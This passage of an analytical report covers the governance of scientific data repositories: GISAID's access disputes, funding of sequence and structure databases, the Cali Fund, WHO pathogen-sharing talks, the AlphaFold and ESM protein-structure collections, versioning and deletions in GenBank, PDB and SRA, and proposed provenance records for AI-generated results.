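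*Control issues* (2023), an investigation by the journal *Science*, reported complaints from several virologists that they had lost their data streams without explanation, apparently because they had criticised GISAID, even mildly. Marion Koopmans of Erasmus University Medical Center recalled several calls from Bogner in "a rather intimidating tone".

The next dispute concerned data feeds, files that GISAID prepared regularly for groups running public analyses of the virus. Nextstrain, which publishes family trees of viruses so that scientists can follow new variants, had received a feed since early 2020, but GISAID stopped updating it on 1 October 2025. *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (Bedford and Neher, 2025) reports that GISAID said its resources were limited and too few people were downloading the data packages on Nextstrain's site. Bedford and Neher reply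 that the feed existed to keep the public trees up to date, and that the packages were a by-product, added so that others could reproduce the work. GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software itself, but Bedford and Neher thought this unworkable because they revise the software continually. They also wanted to keep their own analyses clearly separate from other people's.

Two other services, outbreak.info and CoV-Spectrum, also lost their feeds. GISAID gave its side in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026), which describes four cases without naming anyone. GISAID accuses one user of sharing personal login details, another of letting anonymous visitors download details of more than 17 million viruses, and a third of leaving a dashboard out of date for long periods while still drawing on the feed. All four kept their ordinary accounts.

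If these accounts are accurate, the first two users broke the promise contributors had relied on, and GISAID had good reason to act. The case against Nextstrain is much weaker. In its statement, GISAID alleges no leak in that case, only that few people downloaded the packages. An ordinary account is also a poor substitute for a feed when a team has to keep trees of millions of viruses current. The Nextstrain team announced in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (Bedford and Neher, 2026) that its GISAID-based trees were on hold indefinitely. It still updates other trees every week from INSDC data, but these miss much of the world because many countries submit mainly to GISAID.

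Under registered access, nobody is supposed to judge a user's project. GISAID followed that rule for ordinary accounts but granted data feeds case by case, so some of the services most useful to public health depended on its discretion. GISAID also writes the terms and investigates breaches, and when the dashboard's developer appealed, GISAID's own Compliance Board heard the case.

*To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* (2025), an opinion article from Think Global Health, concludes that governments cannot build an international system around an organisation that can restrict access on its own. It also criticises the INSDC for allowing anonymous downloads and having almost no governance, and warns that governments could cut the funding of state-run databases or block access during a political dispute. It favours a database run by WHO, with open but traceable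 access. It also describes Pathoplexus, a small scientist-led database that is still growing slowly, as promising.

### Who pays, and what the repositories are worth

Public money supports most of the open repositories. *National biodiversity data infrastructures* notes that national and European funders pay for the INSDC on behalf of researchers everywhere. GISAID has a mix of funding sources, and GISAID (2026) lists partnerships with Germany and with public institutions in eleven other countries, including Argentina and South Africa.

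The best-known estimate of value concerns the European Bioinformatics Institute, which commissioned it from the consultancy Frontier Economics. The consultants combined web traffic with a survey of more than 2,500 users. EMBL reports their main findings:

- Users save an average of 11 hours a week, which adds up to productivity gains of £11.8 billion a year.
- 71% of respondents said the institute enables work that would otherwise be impossible or need much more time and effort.
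- More than a third build new tools and databases on top of its data.
- 42% said its data contribute to the development of AI and machine-learning models.

The estimated saving of eleven hours a week is more than a quarter of a normal working week, and it depends on what users believe they would have done without the databases. Heavy users may also be more likely to answer such a survey. As a rough check, at £30 to £40 an hour the saving is worth £15,000 to £20,000 per user each year, so the total implies about 600,000 to 800,000 such users worldwide. That is high but not absurd for an institute whose nucleotide archive alone has about 500,000 web visitors a month.

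The costs are far smaller than the benefits. A 2016 assessment put the institute's running costs at about £47 million a year. Costs have risen since, but even if they had tripled and the new estimate of the benefits were ten times too high, the benefits would still be about eight times the costs.

The repositories' benefits compare well with their costs, but their funding is still not secure. Elbe and Buckland-Merrett's interviewees said that funders find databases less attractive than research projects and dislike commitments with no end date. The Los Alamos influenza database closed after CDC support declined. A few governments also pay for benefits that are spread across the world, so each has some reason to hope that another will pay instead.

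The risk of relying on US government funding became more obvious in 2025. In May the government cancelled Harvard University's federal research grants, including the one that supported FlyBase, the main database of fruit-fly genetics. FlyBase had to lay off staff and ask its users for donations. That spring the White House also proposed cutting the 2026 budget of the National Institutes of Health, which runs GenBank, by about 40%, but Congress refused. Inflation is also straining the Protein Data Bank's budget, though more slowly. If GenBank suddenly lost funding, copies held elsewhere would preserve its existing sequences, but it would still need people to check new ones.

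AI companies use these repositories without having to pay for them. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on public data and later shared the predictions, but the repositories' terms did not require it to.

### The Cali Fund

Governments have tried to charge companies for using sequence data, mainly to pay for conservation rather than for databases. Under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, countries have sovereign rights over their natural resources, so a country can ask for a share of the benefits before it lets a company collect a plant or a microbe. But once somebody has posted the organism's DNA sequence online, a company can often work from the sequence without contacting the country. Negotiators call such sequence data "digital sequence information".

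At a summit in Cali, Colombia, in 2024, governments created a fund to collect payments from companies that profit from genetic sequence data, and it opened in February 2025. They set an indicative rate of 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue for companies that exceed two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Universities and public databases do not have to pay.

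Suppose a drug company that passes the size test has annual revenue of $400 million and a profit of $60 million. One per cent of its profit is $600,000 and 0.1% of its revenue is $400,000, so it would pay less on revenue. The two amounts are equal when profit is 10% of revenue. A company with a thinner margin would pay less on profit, and one that makes a loss would owe nothing on that basis.

The fund's designers mentioned raising $1 billion a year, which at 0.1% of revenue would require payments from companies with combined revenue of $1 trillion. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports that the fund had received $7,085 by October 2026. The money came from three small payers, including TierraViva AI, a British AI company that paid $1,000.

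The main reason is that payment is voluntary. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, points out that a company may ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. Companies also want countries to recognise the fund's certificates of payment, because otherwise they might have to pay again under national law. The drug industry's international federation raises the more basic objection that the scheme overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how companies use data to discover medicines. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports, based on documents, that the federation lobbied for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale.

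At the next summit, in Armenia in October 2026, the president submitted a draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. The draft would keep the rates, try out annual certificates and set up a working group to develop the scheme. It would also let the fund pay out early, under a temporary formula, once it holds $150 million, about 21,000 times what the fund had collected.

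Governments listed AI services related to sequence data among the sectors that should contribute, so the scheme plainly covers a large company that sells protein designs from a model trained on GenBank. The case is harder for a general AI company with revenue of $50 billion and only a minor business in biology. Its suggested contribution on the revenue basis would still be $50 million a year. The draft decision invites views on what counts as "direct and indirect use" of sequences, and on charging for particular products and services instead. Charging by product would help the general AI company, but someone would have to decide which products draw on sequence data, and that is difficult when a model was trained on millions of records.

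### Sharing pathogens under the Pandemic Agreement

WHO's member states are negotiating separate terms for dangerous pathogens. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty, on 20 May 2025, according to WHO, but left its most contested part to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and in return would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Under the treaty text, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. Countries cannot sign the treaty until they agree on the annex.

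WHO member states have not yet finalised the Pandemic Agreement's annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). After talks in November 2026, negotiators were aiming to have it ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists some of the points still open in September, including which pathogens the system covers, what part laboratories and sequence databases play in it, and to whom its advisory group reports. Negotiators had also asked for a paper on how WHO might formally recognise certain databases.

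GISAID has argued to the negotiators that registering users protects contributors' rights and guards against falsified data. WHO's choice of databases will also affect AI developers, who have no obligations under the annex while it remains a draft. If WHO recognises only databases that identify their users, developers who want the newest outbreak sequences may have to register and accept conditions on their use. If it recognises the INSDC as it now operates, developers could keep downloading the sequences anonymously, and countries would have no direct way to know who had trained models on them.

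## Where did AI-predicted protein structures find a home?

The Protein Data Bank was the obvious place for AI-predicted protein structures, but since 2006 it has accepted only structures based largely on experiment. Google DeepMind therefore worked with a public institute to set up a new database for its predictions. Meta predicted about three times as many structures and hosted them itself. Both companies later broke up the teams responsible, so the two collections offer a rough test of whether scientific data can outlast a company's interest in producing it.

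### Why the Protein Data Bank refused computed models

For decades the Protein Data Bank accepted computed models as well as experimental structures. Many of the models came from homology modelling, which predicts a protein's structure from the known structure of another protein with a similar sequence, assuming that the two fold in much the same way. In November 2005 the archive's American centre brought experimenters and modellers together at Rutgers University to decide what to do with computed models. They agreed unanimously that the archive should hold only structures "substantially determined by experimental measurements" (Berman, Burley and colleagues, 2006, *Outcome of a Workshop on Archiving Structural Models of Biological Macromolecules*).

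One problem was that models already far outnumbered experimental structures, and an American programme was about to determine several thousand more structures, each of which could serve as a template for many new models. Curators had also spent a lot of time on models, and the archive had never had a clear policy for checking them. The participants wanted every model to carry an estimate of its accuracy, but they could not agree on how to calculate it. If the archive had accepted all these models, most of its entries would have been predictions, and users would have had no consistent way to tell good ones from bad.

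The boundary between experimental structures and models was blurred even then. Berman and colleagues point out that every experimental structure is to some extent a model, since scientists infer the atoms' positions from measurements. The word "substantially" let the archive keep accepting mixed cases, such as a known structure fitted into a microscope's map of a larger complex.

wwPDB (2006), the partnership that runs the archive, announced the rule in August 2006 and applied it from 15 October. It kept the older models available in a separate area.

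The rule has since also helped scientists test predictions, because the archive's structures rest on measurements. A team that predicted millions of protein pairs in 2026 checked its method against about 2,000 experimental structures that were newer than the AI model's training data. If the archive had kept mixing models with experimental structures, the team would first have had to remove the models.

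### A separate archive for models

The workshop also recommended a second public archive, for computed models published in papers, and a single website for searching both kinds of structure. Neither was ready when the Protein Data Bank changed its rule. ModelArchive, run from the University of Basel, began accepting new models only in 2013. According to the paper *ModelArchive*, the rule change left models scattered in incompatible formats and without the details others needed to reuse them. The rule was sensible, but the partners introduced it with two months' notice, and scientists waited seven years for a replacement archive.

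Depositors at ModelArchive must describe how they made a model and estimate its accuracy. Staff send back incomplete submissions but do not reject a model because confidence in it is low. The 2005 workshop had asked for the same thing, "quality assessment, but not a quality veto". Depositors may keep a model private until their paper appears, and staff remind them every year about unreleased models.

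By the end of 2024 the archive held 618,491 models from 279 depositors in 43 countries, including 1,373 that came from the Protein Data Bank. The American Protein Data Bank centre now shows some of the archive's models on its site, and a network called 3D-Beacons searches several collections of structures at once. Together these services come close to the single website the workshop wanted.

ModelArchive works well for a laboratory that has modelled a few proteins or a few thousand for a study. By the end of 2024, the AlphaFold Database was about 350 times as large as ModelArchive, and nearly all of its structures came from one method.

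### How the AlphaFold Database works

Google DeepMind launched the AlphaFold Database in 2021 with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI). The institute is part of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), a research organisation funded mainly by governments.

Google DeepMind supplied AlphaFold 2 and the original predictions. AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence from UniProt, lines it up with related sequences from other organisms and predicts the position of each atom, along with a confidence score for each amino acid. EMBL-EBI runs the website, the help desk and the interface that other programs use to fetch entries. EMBL-EBI already managed UniProt with two partners, so it could base the identifiers on UniProt's. For example, the prediction for protein P40763 has the identifier AF-P40763-F1.

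Google also handles part of the distribution. EMBL-EBI's download server offers sets of predictions for 46 organisms, but users download the whole collection from Google Cloud (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*).

The licence, CC BY 4.0, lets anyone copy, adapt or sell the data if they credit the source. A drug company can therefore use the predictions without registering or paying. EMBL counted more than 3.4 million users in 190 countries by March 2026.

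The AlphaFold Database grew to more than 214 million predictions in 2022, covering most of the protein sequences then in UniProt. It then went without a major update for about three years while UniProt kept changing. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) reports that by mid-2025, 631 of the database's 20,504 human entries no longer matched UniProt. Google DeepMind still had an AlphaFold team during this time, so its partnership was not enough to keep the database current.

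On 7 October 2025 the partners renewed their agreement and updated the database to match UniProt again (EMBL, 2025). The update raised the total to 241 million and added isoforms, different versions of a protein that a cell can make from the same gene. It also let users download the sequence alignment behind each prediction. EMBL did not announce how long the new agreement would last or who would pay for it.

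### Predictions from outside the partnership

In February 2026 EMBL-EBI began accepting large datasets from other scientists into the AlphaFold Database. Contributors must have used AlphaFold 2 and give a strong scientific reason for including their data, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets*. The database credits them on each entry's page and in the file. The first datasets included more than 17 million bacterial proteins from the AllTheBacteria project and improved predictions for the parasites *Trypanosoma* and *Leishmania* from a laboratory in Edinburgh.

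The next addition, in March 2026, needed far more computing. Proteins often work in groups called complexes, but until then the database had shown each protein alone. Martin Steinegger's laboratory at Seoul National University and the chip company NVIDIA adapted the AlphaFold method to predict complexes faster, and NVIDIA provided the computers. EMBL-EBI brought the partners together, helped analyse the results and added them to the database with Google DeepMind. Repeating the calculations would take about 17 million hours on a graphics processor, according to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*. If a processor costs $2 an hour to rent, that is $34 million, a strong reason to do the work once and share the results.

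The partners chose to show only some of their predicted complexes on the website. *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, by Han, Tsenkov and colleagues, reports that they predicted about 23 million pairs of identical proteins, but only about 7% met their standard for high confidence. The website shows those roughly 1.7 million pairs, and EMBL planned to offer another 18 million less certain ones for bulk download. The partners held back 7.6 million pairs of different proteins because their test seemed to favour pairs whose two members resembled each other.

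This policy is stricter than ModelArchive's, and it suits a website that many non-specialists use. A student who looks up a protein probably won't know how to interpret a doubtful complex, but a specialist can still download one and examine it.

By September 2026 the database contained more than 260 million predictions, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. The bacterial proteins and the complexes accounted for nearly all the growth since October 2025. The new entries were still based on Google DeepMind's model, but other organisations had done most of the computing.

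### How viral proteins came in

At first the database left out viral proteins, even though virologists had uses for them, such as designing vaccines and antiviral drugs. EMBL-EBI gave no reason for the omission when it announced the viral datasets in February 2026.

The cause was probably technical. Many viruses make one long protein chain, called a polyprotein, which enzymes cut into several working proteins. A sequence database may list only the uncut chain, and predicting the structure of that chain is of limited use. AlphaFold 2 also relies on related sequences, which can be hard to find for viral proteins. The scientists who deposited 67,715 viral models in ModelArchive had to build their own collection of viral sequences to get better alignments for most of the models. In its announcement, EMBL-EBI did not raise the separate question of whether a host should restrict some viral data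 for safety.

The AlphaFold Database had no viral models, so several universities built their own collections. A group at Lund University built a database of nearly 27,000 models. Scientists at the University of Glasgow created Viro3D, which covers more than 85,000 proteins from over 4,400 viruses. Steinegger's laboratory produced the largest collection, the Big Fantastic Virus Database, with more than 350,000 predictions.

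In February 2026 EMBL-EBI added the Glasgow and Seoul collections to the AlphaFold Database. The database's home page now has a "Pandemic Preparedness" section for proteins from human and animal viruses that could cause a pandemic. Virologists had waited more than four years for the main database to include such proteins, but they still had predictions in the meantime, because Google DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2 for others to run. For the same reason, a database host could not keep a prediction out of circulation just by leaving it out.

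### What happened to Meta's atlas

In November 2022 Meta AI released the ESM Metagenomic Atlas, with predicted structures for more than 600 million proteins found through metagenomics. In metagenomics, biologists sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil or seawater without growing the organisms in it. This yields huge numbers of proteins about which they know almost nothing beyond their sequences. Meta's prediction system, ESMFold, was up to 60 times faster than existing methods. The company hosted the atlas itself, but the licence let anyone reuse the data, even commercially.

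Meta disbanded its ESMFold group of about a dozen scientists during company-wide lay-offs in spring 2023, months after the release. Today in the Markets' *Meta disbands protein-folding team in shift towards commercial AI* cites three people familiar with the restructuring and describes the move as a sign that Meta was giving up purely scientific projects.

The atlas outlasted the team. In February 2025 the scientists who run ModelArchive still listed it as a widely used resource, with 772 million proteins. But the people who understood the method best had left, and the next atlas came from another organisation.

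On 27 May 2026 Biohub, a biomedical institute that Meta's founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan created, released a new ESM Atlas with 1.1 billion predicted structures. That is about 300 million more than its predecessor had, according to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*. Alex Rives, the last author on Meta's ESMFold paper, led the work. Anyone can download the data from Amazon's cloud without an account. Most of the atlas has the same licence as the AlphaFold Database, but the parts that include other organisations' data have a licence that requires people to share any adapted version on the same terms.

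The new atlas is a successor to Meta's rather than a new version of it. Biohub predicted the structures from scratch with a new model, ESMFold2, and its *ESM Atlas* does not list Meta's collection among its outside sources. A scientist who cited an entry in the old atlas therefore cannot assume that the new one contains it. Biologists now have a better resource, but Meta did not plan this. The new atlas exists because Rives continued the work elsewhere and Biohub, which Meta's founder happened to fund, paid for it.

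### Newer models with stricter terms

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2024, can predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules, including potential drugs. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) explains that scientists could use most of its abilities for free, but through the company's server. The company's terms prohibited using the results commercially or to train a similar prediction system.

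These terms still apply when an archive accepts a prediction. ModelArchive normally requires a permissive licence but makes an exception for AlphaFold 3 predictions. It displays the company's terms next to each prediction and withholds the prediction from automated services that promise their users permissive terms, so a scientist who searches only those services will not find it.

The same terms would conflict with the AlphaFold Database's licence. That may be why EMBL-EBI accepts only AlphaFold 2 datasets, although it did not explain the rule. The public database is still growing, but with an older method. In March 2026, nearly two years after AlphaFold 3 appeared, the partners added complexes predicted with an extension of AlphaFold 2.

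Google chose a middle course for a later resource, the AlphaGenome Atlas, which has predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to human DNA. Each of the genome's roughly three billion letters can change to any of three others. Academics can use the atlas for free, and companies will get access through Google Cloud, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease*. Celera's terms in 2001 distinguished between academics and companies in much the same way.

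Commercial value probably explains much of the change. Drug developers need to know how a molecule attaches to its target, which AlphaFold 3 can predict and AlphaFold 2 mostly cannot. Google DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, has kept its own newer model proprietary. But better models do not always come with stricter terms. Biohub reports that ESMFold2 outperforms AlphaFold 3, and has released it with no limits on commercial use. Biohub is a research institute with philanthropic backing, so it can afford to give away a model that a company might prefer to sell.

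### A repository for the models themselves

A host that keeps only predictions cannot predict the structure of a newly discovered protein. To do that, it needs the AI model, including its weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. EMBL-EBI's *BioAIrepo* describes a pilot repository for biological AI models that EMBL-EBI opened in February 2026. Scientists can deposit a model's weights there with a description and links to the data they used to build and test the model.

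BioAIrepo is part of BioStudies, an existing EMBL-EBI database. It opened with a selected set of models for tasks such as analysing microscope images and predicting protein structures. EMBL-EBI is still working out a standard way to describe models from different fields and a simpler way to submit them.

BioAIrepo would have been useful in a case like Meta's, where a team disbands but its model is open. If a public institute holds the weights, other scientists can keep making predictions without the company's website. The repository doesn't help with a model like Isomorphic's, because it can keep only what developers are willing to share.

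### What still depends on Google

Moon (2026) reports in *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* that Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team in July 2026 to concentrate on Gemini, its general-purpose AI model. Many of the team's members had already left for competitors, according to *Leállította a Nobel-díjat nyert AlphaFold-projektet a Google Deepmind*, on the Hungarian news site HWSW. Randolph writes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that scientists were not alarmed, because AlphaFold had largely done what its makers built it to do and researchers elsewhere were already taking the work forward.

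Events so far have supported that view. EMBL-EBI was still posting updates in September, two months after the news. Its staff run the website, the licence lets anyone keep using and copying the data, and laboratories on several continents can run AlphaFold 2. When Meta's team disbanded, its users had no public institute to rely on and waited three years for a new atlas. Still, a few months is a short test, and the harm from an outdated database builds slowly. The partners took years to correct the earlier lapse.

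Some of the dependence on Google would be fairly easy to reduce. EMBL-EBI directs people to Google Cloud for the full collection, but the licence allows other institutions to host complete copies. The partners have not announced an exchange of full copies like the INSDC's, though setting one up would mainly take storage and a commitment to keep the copies identical.

Computing power is a harder problem, because somebody has to predict structures for each year's new proteins, and complexes need especially large amounts of computing. NVIDIA provided the computers in 2026, which made the database less dependent on Google but gave it another corporate partner that could lose interest. A public funder could pay for the computing, though one large round of predictions might cost about half as much as running all of EMBL-EBI did in 2016.

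EMBL-EBI depends on Google most of all for better predictions. As long as EMBL-EBI's database accepts only AlphaFold 2 predictions, and Google DeepMind keeps restrictive terms on later versions, its accuracy will stay close to what the company achieved in 2021. EMBL-EBI could accept predictions from open models such as ESMFold2 instead, but it would have to label which model made each entry, and users could no longer assume that a confidence score means the same thing throughout the database.

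## How do repositories record where an entry came from and how it has changed?

A database has to label which model made each prediction. It also has to track changes to its entries, because a paper may cite an entry that later looks quite different. Sequence and structure repositories have dealt with both problems for decades with version numbers and rules about who may edit a record.

### Who may change a GenBank record

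In a GenBank identifier such as AB123456.2, the accession number before the dot never changes. The version number after it goes up by one whenever the submitter changes the sequence, even by a single letter. Changes to the annotation, such as a gene's name or supposed function, don't affect the version number. Two scientists who cite AB123456.2 therefore used the same sequence, but they may have read different descriptions of it.

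Submitters can update their records at any time by emailing NCBI a complete new sequence or an edited table of annotations, as NCBI's *Updating Information on GenBank Records* explains. Outsiders cannot make these changes, so a record remains evidence of what a particular laboratory reported. But a mistake can stay in place for years if the submitter has retired or ignores email. Biologists have had two ways to work around this restriction.

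Third-party annotation let a scientist who had reanalysed somebody else's sequence submit the new interpretation as a separate record that listed the accession numbers of the originals. A peer-reviewed paper had to support it. The INSDC accepted annotations based on laboratory work or peer-reviewed computation, but not the bare output of a gene-finding program. INSDC (2024) announced that it would stop taking new annotations of either kind after January 2025, citing the complexity of the submission process and changes in data-analysis technology. Scientists can still submit assemblies built from other people's data, but NCBI's *Third PArty (TPA) Sequence* rules out submissions that change only the annotation.

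A biologist who finds a wrong gene function in another laboratory's record can therefore no longer publish a correction beside it in GenBank. This is a real loss now that AI systems could propose such corrections in bulk. However, the old scheme would have needed changes to handle AI-generated corrections, because it required a peer-reviewed paper for every record.

RefSeq, the other way to work around the rule, is still available. NCBI's *The Reference Sequence (RefSeq) Database*, a handbook chapter last updated in 2012, compares a RefSeq entry to a review article and the GenBank records behind it to research papers. For the measles virus, for example, NCBI's curators read the literature and changed the gene annotations in the RefSeq copy, but the submitter's record stayed the same. NCBI keeps outdated versions available and invites corrections from outsiders.

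The same arrangement would suit AI results. A host could keep a model's output exactly as the developer deposited it, and specialists could publish corrected copies that point back to the original.

### How the Protein Data Bank replaces a structure

The Protein Data Bank gives depositors more room to revise their work. Since October 2017 they have been able to improve a published structure without changing its accession code, according to *PDB Entry Versioning*, a page from PDBj, the archive's Japanese centre. A change to the atoms' positions, the sequence or the chemical description creates a new major version, and any other change creates a minor one. The archive keeps every major version but only the latest minor version of each, so readers can recover earlier coordinates but not every earlier wording of the entry's descriptive text.

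Entry 6M17, which shows part of the coronavirus spike protein attached to its human receptor, has been revised for different reasons. RCSB PDB, the American centre, explains that versions 1.1 to 1.5 corrected details such as references to other databases. In version 2.0 the coordinates changed because the archive was updating how it represents sugars in all its structures. In version 3.0, the authors supplied corrected coordinates. A scientist who had used version 2.0 to study how the virus attaches to cells would want to check version 3.0, but could probably ignore versions 1.1 to 1.5.

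According to EMDataResource, a site for structures from electron microscopy, depositors may replace the coordinates of an entry once a year, and a lead scientist may do so for at most three entries a year. Depositors cannot change the experimental data, so if they reinterpret their measurements, other scientists can still test the new interpretation against the original evidence.

Sometimes a new entry with a different code replaces an old one, which the archive then marks as obsolete. PDBj's *All obsoleted PDB entries* lists these cases by date. For example, 8Z5L replaced 8Y0S on 8 May 2024, while 7DJU, 7DJV and 7DJW became obsolete that April with no replacement. The old files can still be downloaded, but many websites send visitors straight to the newer entry, as the mailing-list post *A few words on obsoleted entries and validation reports* explains. This is convenient, but a reader in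 a hurry may not notice that the paper cited the older entry.

### The coronavirus sequences that disappeared

A removal that leaves no such public list can hide data that scientists need. NCBI's Sequence Read Archive (SRA) stores the raw output of sequencing machines. In March 2020, researchers at Wuhan University deposited coronavirus data there. In June they asked NCBI to remove it, and NCBI agreed.

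In *Recovery of Deleted Deep Sequencing Data* (Bloom, 2021), Jesse Bloom, who studies viral evolution at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, describes how he found the gap. Another paper included a table of all the coronavirus data in the SRA on 30 March 2020. Of the 282 entries, 241 belonged to a Wuhan project that Bloom had never heard of. He searched the SRA for the project's number and found nothing. When he searched for individual entries, he got a message that NCBI had removed them.

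NCBI also keeps copies of SRA files on commercial cloud services. Bloom worked out the pattern of their web addresses and used it to download from Google Cloud 97 of the 99 missing files he wanted. People who had saved the other two before the removal later supplied them. From these files he reconstructed partial sequences of 13 viruses from outpatients in Wuhan.

The information had never vanished completely, because a paper by the Wuhan researchers in *Small*, a chemistry journal, listed the mutations they had found. But specialists in viral evolution had overlooked the paper, and Bloom argues that, in practice, removing the data meant that nobody knew the sequences existed.

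The reasons for the removal remain unclear. The researchers told NCBI that they were updating the data and had submitted it to another website, but Bloom found no public copy elsewhere. In July 2021, after Bloom had posted his findings, a Chinese health official said instead that the journal had mistakenly cut the statement saying where the data was, so the researchers decided to delete the data too. The data appeared in a Chinese public database that month.

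The National Library of Medicine (NLM), NCBI's parent body, commissioned an independent review. NLM's *Root Cause Analysis* reports that staff had mistakenly withdrawn the sequences instead of suppressing them. Suppression would have left them available by accession number. NCBI then rechecked other requests from the pandemic and in 2023 moved 25 more coronavirus sequences from withdrawn to suppressed, according to NLM Technical Bulletin's *Sequence Read Archive Data Status Change* (2023). So the mistake had happened at other times, but apparently not on a large scale.

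Bloom also thought the sequences shed light on how the pandemic began, but this claim has held up less well. Débarre and Hensel (2025), in *A Critical Reexamination of Recovered SARS-CoV-2 Sequencing Data*, point out that the data gave a collection date of 30 January 2020, when the outbreak was already weeks old. Bloom's dataset already had 507 full genomes from before February. The table that had led him to the project included the collection date, but he replaced it with the phrase "early in epidemic".

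In *The Data are Insufficient to Confidently Root the SARS-CoV-2 Phylogenetic Tree* (Bloom, 2025), Bloom replies that he used the Wuhan researchers' own description and that the date may be approximate. The same project dates five control samples to 15 January, though its researchers say they collected them between November and January. Bloom is right that such dates can be rough, but he has no evidence that these samples were older. Débarre and Hensel have the better case on this point, and the sequences probably provide little evidence about the virus's origin.

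The removal was a failure of record-keeping either way. Bloom learned the researchers' stated reason only because the NIH sent him their email. He recovered most of the files only because copies had survived in the cloud, and he warns that such recovery works for only some deleted entries. The SRA holds more than 13 million entries, so its staff cannot investigate the reason for every removal request.

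When NCBI removes a record, it could leave a public notice at the accession number giving the date, who requested the removal and the general reason, even when the data itself must stay hidden. The preprint server medRxiv goes further and keeps withdrawn papers readable. AI developers will need a similar policy because they also retract results, as OpenAI has done with some of its mathematical manuscripts.

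### What a citation needs to survive an update

Most changes to scientific records are routine, but they can still break a citation. Suppose a 2023 paper reports that a drug binds to the amino acid at position 250 of a human enzyme. The paper relies on a structure from the AlphaFold Database and cites it only by its identifier. Google DeepMind predicted that structure from a sequence that was in UniProt in April 2021.

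UniProt then corrects the sequence, which was missing 12 amino acids near the start. In October 2025 the AlphaFold Database updates its predictions to match UniProt. The identifier stays the same, but the amino acid the authors meant is now at position 262. A reader who looks up position 250 finds the amino acid that used to be at position 238 and may decide that the authors were wrong.

This example is invented, but the problem is common. *3DSeqCheck*, which presents a tool for comparing a structure file with its UniProt entry, breaks down the 631 human predictions that no longer matched UniProt in mid-2025. In 295 of them, UniProt had added or removed amino acids, as in the example. Another 220 had the same length but a different sequence, which is harder to spot because the numbering still seems right. UniProt had made the entries for the other 116 redundant, so a reader might not find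 them.

The authors could have prevented the confusion by including a few more details:

| Detail | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|
| The prediction's identifier and file version | Look for the file the authors used instead of the current one |
| The UniProt accession number and sequence version | Recover the sequence that the model received |
| The type of amino acid as well as its position, such as "lysine 250" | Notice that the numbering may have shifted |
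| The name and version of the AI model | Tell a change in the sequence from a change in the method |
| A checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents | Confirm that a copy from any source is identical |

A checksum cannot restore an old file that the database no longer offers, so authors whose conclusions depend on a particular prediction should deposit a copy with the paper. The AlphaFold Database's licence allows this. The Protein Data Bank keeps its old versions and puts the version in the file name, so a copied file still shows which version it is. For example, RCSB PDB names the second major version of entry 1ABC pdb_00001abc_xyz_v2-0.cif.gz.

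### A minimum record for an AI output

The same details, with a few additions, would make a reasonable minimum record for any AI-generated result. The host would assign the accession number and version, and the depositor would supply the rest.

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact release, and who ran it | A company may change a model without changing its name |
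| Inputs or prompt | The sequence and alignment, or the full prompt and any attached files | Different inputs can explain different results |
| Settings | Any random seed, the number of attempts and how the depositor chose among them | The best of 10,000 attempts may owe more to luck than a first attempt |
| Date | When the model ran, and whether the date is exact | Bloom and his critics disagreed over one vague date |
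| Human edits | What people changed, with the unedited output attached | Readers can separate the model's errors from later ones |
| Licence | The terms for both the model and its output | AlphaFold 3's restrictions follow its predictions into other archives |
| Earlier records | The accession number and version of each record used as input | A correction to one of them may undermine the result |

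The last field would let a host act on corrections automatically. If each protein design lists the UniProt sequence and the experimental structure it started from, then when UniProt changes a sequence, software can find every design that depends on it. GenBank already requires third-party records to list the accession numbers of all the sequences they are based on.

This field cannot cover everything a model learned in training. AlphaFold 2's predictions reflect patterns from a large part of the Protein Data Bank, and nobody could say which structures influenced a given prediction. For training data, a depositor can at most name the datasets and the date when the developer collected them.

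Some developers will object to publishing their prompts, which may reveal commercial plans or a valuable technique. A host could let them deposit a prompt privately for a fixed time, as GenBank does with sequences awaiting publication. An AI agent that works on a proof for several days may take thousands of steps, so the depositor could store the full log as a separate file and put only a summary and a checksum in the main record.

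Even a complete record does not guarantee that anyone can repeat the work, because a company may retire the model and many models give different answers to the same prompt. The unedited output is therefore the most important thing to keep, just as the measurements are the most important thing to keep for an experimental structure. Filling in the form should not take much effort, because the software that runs a model already has most of this information and could enter it.

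### Why machine-made records need labels before others train on them

A label showing that a model made a record is most useful if it is there from the start. If a developer trains another model on an unlabelled prediction, correcting the prediction later does not change that model, and retraining may be expensive.

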